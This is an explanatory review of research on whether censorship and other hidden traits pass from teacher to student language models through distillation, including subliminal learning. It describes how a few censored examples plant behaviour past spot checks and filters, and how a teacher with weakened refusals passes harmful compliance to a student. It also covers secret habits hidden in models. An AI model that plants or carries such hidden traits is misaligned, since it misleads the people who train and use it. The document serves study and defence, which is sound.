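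### What this means for filtering training data

Ten examples out of 1,010 are about 1% of the data, and 30 out of 1,030 are about 3%. Their share of the text is probably smaller, because worked reasoning is usually much longer than a paragraph about Taiwan.

Spot checks will often miss such a small share. Someone who reads 50 of the 1,010 examples at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten censored ones. A filter that caught 90 of 100 censored answers in a set of this size would also leave ten, which could still have a large effect.

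Searching by subject should work much better in this case because reasoning problems seldom mention Taiwan. Subject searches would be harder in a general collection of conversations, where Taiwan also comes up in questions about computer chips, tea and holidays. A search for refusal phrases would miss the official-line answers, and a search for empty reasoning would also flag harmless replies to simple queries.

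The experiment doesn't show whether a student needs ten censored answers or needs them to make up 1% of its training data. Naseh and colleagues always used the same 1,000 reasoning examples, so the number and the share rose together. If the share matters, a few dozen censored answers would have little effect in a set the size of DeepSeek's, where 1% would be about 8,000 examples. That would fit the very low censorship rates the same team found in DeepSeek's released students. A tester could separate the two explanations by adding ten censored answers to 100,000 ordinary examples and measuring how much of the effect remains.

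### What else the students learned

The students also became more likely to censor other political subjects. Naseh and colleagues asked them 200 questions, 20 from each of ten sensitive categories other than Taiwan. Censorship rose with the number of Taiwan examples, though less than it did for questions about Taiwan. The paper shows these rates only in a graph.

As the number of Taiwan examples increased, the students also answered more biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing any reasoning. These answers weren't necessarily wrong, and the students' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, didn't fall.

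Both side effects suggest that the students learned something broader than "give Beijing's position on Taiwan". They may have learned to give stock replies to political questions, or to skip reasoning when a question doesn't look like a reasoning problem. A tester could check how broad the lesson was by asking about independence for Scotland or Catalonia. If a student gives stock answers to those questions too, it has learned to avoid a type of question that extends beyond Chinese subjects.

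The result may also depend on Qwen. Alibaba's models already had some political censorship, so the ten examples may have strengthened it rather than created it. A model that had never learned to repeat the official line might need more examples. Naseh and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with an American model.

Rager and colleagues found refusals in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained by distillation, which suggests that American models, too, can learn censorship by imitation. We don't know how many examples it took.

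### How a trait can pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. Researchers instruct a teacher model to prefer an animal, such as owls, and then have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these sequences comes to prefer owls too, although the sequences never mention them. According to Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the effect persisted after the researchers filtered the sequences for proper formatting.

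If political censorship could spread like this, filtering the data by subject wouldn't help. Egan and colleagues give the example of a politically biased model that writes code or mathematical reasoning for other models to learn from. Its bias could pass to them even if the data contained nothing political.

#### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as the teacher. As Egan and colleagues summarise it, one sufficiently small training step on text the teacher has written, on any subject, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

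A hypothetical model with two weights shows why. When the model writes numbers, its single output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 0.5 for each unit of the second. Increasing the second weight also makes the model more likely to name owls. A developer creates the teacher by adding d = (0.1, 0.2) to the weights, which raises the number output by 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2.

The student starts from the original weights and trains to match the teacher's numbers. Each weight moves in proportion to its effect on the output, so the training step is

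s = η × 0.2 × (1, 0.5)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The second weight goes up, even though the data contain only numbers, and the student becomes slightly more likely to name owls.

The same reasoning applies to a model with billions of weights. Let J be a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. For a small change d and training that reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's step is s = ηJᵀJd. Multiplying the two changes together weight by weight and adding up the results gives

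d · s = η|Jd|²

This number can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. It is positive whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs the student trains on.

The argument fails if the student has a different base model. In another two-weight model, raising the second weight might lower the number output while still making owls more likely. Training this model to raise its number output would then lower the second weight, making the model less likely to name owls. Real models from different developers often don't have the same number of weights, so there is no common direction for a student to move in. Most of the differences between their outputs are also unrelated to the trait.

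Even for models that share a base, the theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes many. It doesn't show how far the student moves or whether anyone would notice the change in its answers. It also doesn't rule out transfer between different base models. Cloud and colleagues did not observe such transfer in their experiments, but later researchers did.

### Exceptions between different models

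*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the largest set of exceptions. In 26 of the 30 pairs it tested, a preference for bears passed from the teacher to a student that was a different model. Some pairs were different sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, so the two could not have started from the same weights. Others combined Pythia with a model from another family, OLMo, or Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with its successor, Qwen3.

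This shows that teacher and student don't need to share starting weights. But many of the pairs were closely related, and Pythia and OLMo break text into similar tokens. Most of these models are also far smaller than the ones companies distil, and a count of successful pairs doesn't measure how strong the preference was in each student.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), changing the base model most clearly affected how strongly a preference passed from teacher to student. The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats, had it write one million number sequences, and trained two student models on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named cats in only a few per cent of its answers, up from none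 in 1,000 before training. A count of successful teacher-student pairs would include both equally and miss this difference in strength.

In other experiments, the teacher's skill did not transfer to a student built on a different base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters in words and then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student built on the same Qwen model and trained on those answers improved at letter counting from about 27% correct to as much as 59.8%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron got 9.5% right, compared with 9.3% for a control student that had learned from an ordinary Qwen model. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly.

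A teacher's habits don't always carry over strongly to a different base model, even one from the same developer. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied Llama models with secret habits, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Students built on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama as their teacher often admitted to the teacher's habit when asked, even after the researchers removed every training example that displayed it. The effect was much smaller in students built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

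One explanation for these differences is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations, and part of that direction is specific to the model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that pushing a model's activations in such a direction helped it predict text from a teacher with the trait, even when the text was unrelated to the trait. A direction from one model was less reliable for predicting another model's text. The paper also found that preferences for some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, were hard to induce this way and didn't pass to students either.

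On that test, political censorship seems able to pass between models with the same base, because Cyberey and Evans could increase or decrease it in a distilled Qwen model by shifting the model's activations. This is only an indication, since they didn't train any student models on the results.

The kind of data may matter too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which ordinary language carried a trait between model families more readily than numbers did. Companies mostly distil on ordinary language, so experiments with numbers could understate their risk. However, Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the student ran with a different system prompt from the one it was trained with, and companies often change system prompts.

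### Measuring how much passes

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, offer a way to compare the strength of transfer across experiments. They divide the change in the student by the change in the teacher:

τ = (treated student − control student) / (altered teacher − original teacher)

Each term is the rate of the behaviour being measured. A ratio of 0 means nothing passed to the student, and a ratio of 1 means the student changed as much as the teacher.

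In their experiment, the behaviour was complying with harmful requests. They weakened the teacher's tendency to refuse by shifting its activations, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student with the same base model on the answers. The control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the strongest alteration raised the teacher's compliance on 100 harmful requests from 4% to 92%. The control student complied with 6% and the treated student with 60%, so

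τ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

The highest reliable ratio for Llama-2-7B-Chat was lower, at about 0.3. This student stayed at 5% or below until the teacher complied with nearly everything, so a strongly altered teacher may transfer its behavior even if a test with a mildly altered one finds no transfer.

The ratio is unreliable when the teacher has barely changed. With the weakest alteration, the Qwen teacher and student each complied with just one more request than their controls, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.00. The team also didn't test a teacher altered in a random direction, so any disturbance to the teacher's writing might have caused some of the student's change. Finally, the experiment tested whether a student picks up the loss of a tendency to refuse. The added tendency to refuse in a censored teacher may not pass to a student as easily.

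### A test with DeepSeek and an American model

CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published a more direct test in July 2026. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the test on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT wanted to improve the student's financial reasoning and find out whether DeepSeek's censorship would also transfer.

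In CTGT's experiment, when the student made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek wrote a short hint at the point where the reasoning went wrong. The student then continued in its own words, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens rather than on DeepSeek's full answers. A control student followed the same procedure but wrote its own hints. The problems covered topics such as option pricing and the present value of future income, and none touched on subjects that China censors.

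To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about something comparable elsewhere. For example, it paired a question about the Great Leap Forward with one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. This helps to separate censorship of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities.

AI judges from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored every answer from 0 to 100. Their scores agreed closely with 96 scores by people (a correlation of 0.948). Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a second-hand account of the test, gives the results for each model as avoidance scores, which are 100 minus the average judges' score:

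| Model | Avoidance, questions about China | Avoidance, matched questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with its own hints | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek's hints | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.39 |

The teacher's large gap is also direct evidence of censorship in the weights of DeepSeek V4 Flash, because CTGT ran the model on its own machines, without a service filter. It did this because an intermediary had blocked some of the questions.

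The student with DeepSeek's hints avoided questions about China slightly less than the original GPT-OSS did. The gap is 1.82 points in Penligent's figures, although cgorlla wrote that every student was within one point of its base model. Either gap is tiny compared with the teacher's 45 points. A rough transfer ratio, using the untrained GPT-OSS in place of an uncensored DeepSeek, is (−1.39 − 0.26) / (45.45 − 0.43), or about −0.04.

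Neither account gives confidence intervals, but Gorlla's post puts the teacher's gap at about seven standard deviations from chance, which implies a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the student's gap were equally uncertain, its 95% interval would run from about −14 to +11. The true interval is probably narrower, because GPT-OSS gave full answers to most questions and its scores should vary less. Even the wide interval rules out the transfer of most of the teacher's censorship. But a transfer ratio of 0.05, comparable to the few per cent in the Llama cat experiment, would add only about two points to the gap, which this test could easily miss.

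### How far the result goes

A test of subliminal learning has to leave political material out of the training data. If CTGT had included DeepSeek's answers about Tiananmen, the student might have imitated them. Leaving them out was therefore reasonable, although several readers on Hacker News objected that the result was obvious, since a model can't learn political censorship from finance problems.

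The critics have a stronger point about how little of DeepSeek's writing reached the student. The teacher supplied hints, and the student trained on its own continuations. If each of the 176 training examples that Penligent lists under this method contributed about 100 tokens, one pass through them covered fewer than 18,000 tokens. The Llama student in the cat experiment trained on a million of its teacher's number sequences and acquired only a faint preference. Semafor's report that CTGT used DeepSeek's outputs as training data makes the student's exposure sound much greater than it was.

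CTGT tested one teacher and one student on one kind of task, and did not establish why the censorship did not transfer. The reason could be the different base models, the small amount of training, or the use of hints. To tell these apart, CTGT could train GPT-OSS on many thousands of DeepSeek's full answers to non-political questions, then do the same with a student built on DeepSeek's own base model.

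Finance data can also be more political than CTGT's problems. In Spörer's tests, DeepSeek's service refused to answer questions about a Chinese liquor company's annual report. A banker might ask it to assess China's property market. A company that distilled DeepSeek on such material could unintentionally collect answers that follow the official line, and its student model could learn them by ordinary imitation.

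CTGT also has a commercial interest, because it sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which worry about inherited censorship. Semafor reports that the models it sells don't use Chinese models. The company has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so other researchers can run the same test on other models. It offers a website where people can try a few queries on the student with DeepSeek's hints.

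### Not acquired, rather than undone

Semafor compared DeepSeek's answer about the detention of Uyghurs with the student model's. DeepSeek's answer denied there was any evidence that the camps existed, while the student's stated that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The article suggested that distillation makes it "easy to strip away censorship".

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. GPT-OSS had almost no gap before CTGT trained it, so there was no political censorship to remove. It answered questions about China because OpenAI had trained it to, and a small amount of finance training didn't change its answers. To show that distillation removes censorship, CTGT would have had to start with a censored student model and measure a drop in censorship. Perplexity ran that kind of test when it retrained R1.

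The difference matters to companies that build on Chinese models. According to Semafor, the software company Cursor used Moonshot AI's Kimi as the base for its coding model, Composer 2. A model built this way starts with Kimi's weights, including any censorship in them. CTGT's result applies only to companies that train an American base model on data from a Chinese one.

CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a Chinese student such as Qwen, where Gorlla expects censorship to be more likely to transfer. But DeepSeek and Alibaba train their own base models, so the theorem gives no more reason to expect transfer from DeepSeek to Qwen than from DeepSeek to GPT-OSS. The result would also be harder to interpret because Qwen is already censored, and finance training could strengthen or weaken that censorship regardless of the teacher. A control student that wrote its own hints, like the one in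 the GPT-OSS test, would help separate this effect from transfer.

The table below gives the most likely result for combinations of teacher, student and data. Predictions for untested combinations are inferences from the experiments above.

| Censored teacher | Student's base model | Training data | Prediction | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reasoning examples and a few official-line answers on Taiwan | Strong censorship on Taiwan, with some spread to other subjects | Yes: 82% with ten answers, 95.5% with 30 |
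| A DeepSeek model | An American model | The same | Strong censorship, perhaps after more examples | Only indirectly, through DeepSeek's 70B Llama student |
| A DeepSeek model | The same DeepSeek base | The same | Strong censorship | Not in a controlled experiment |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Finance problems with short hints from the teacher | No detectable censorship | Yes: gap of −1.39 points, against 45.45 for the teacher |
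| A DeepSeek model | An American model | Many full answers, none political | None, or a few per cent of the teacher's | Not for censorship; mixed results for other traits |
| A DeepSeek model | A Qwen model | Many full answers, none political | Little from the teacher, but Qwen's own censorship may change | No |
| A DeepSeek model | The same DeepSeek base | Many full answers, none political | Partial transfer | Not for censorship; ratios up to 0.61 for weakened refusals in other models |
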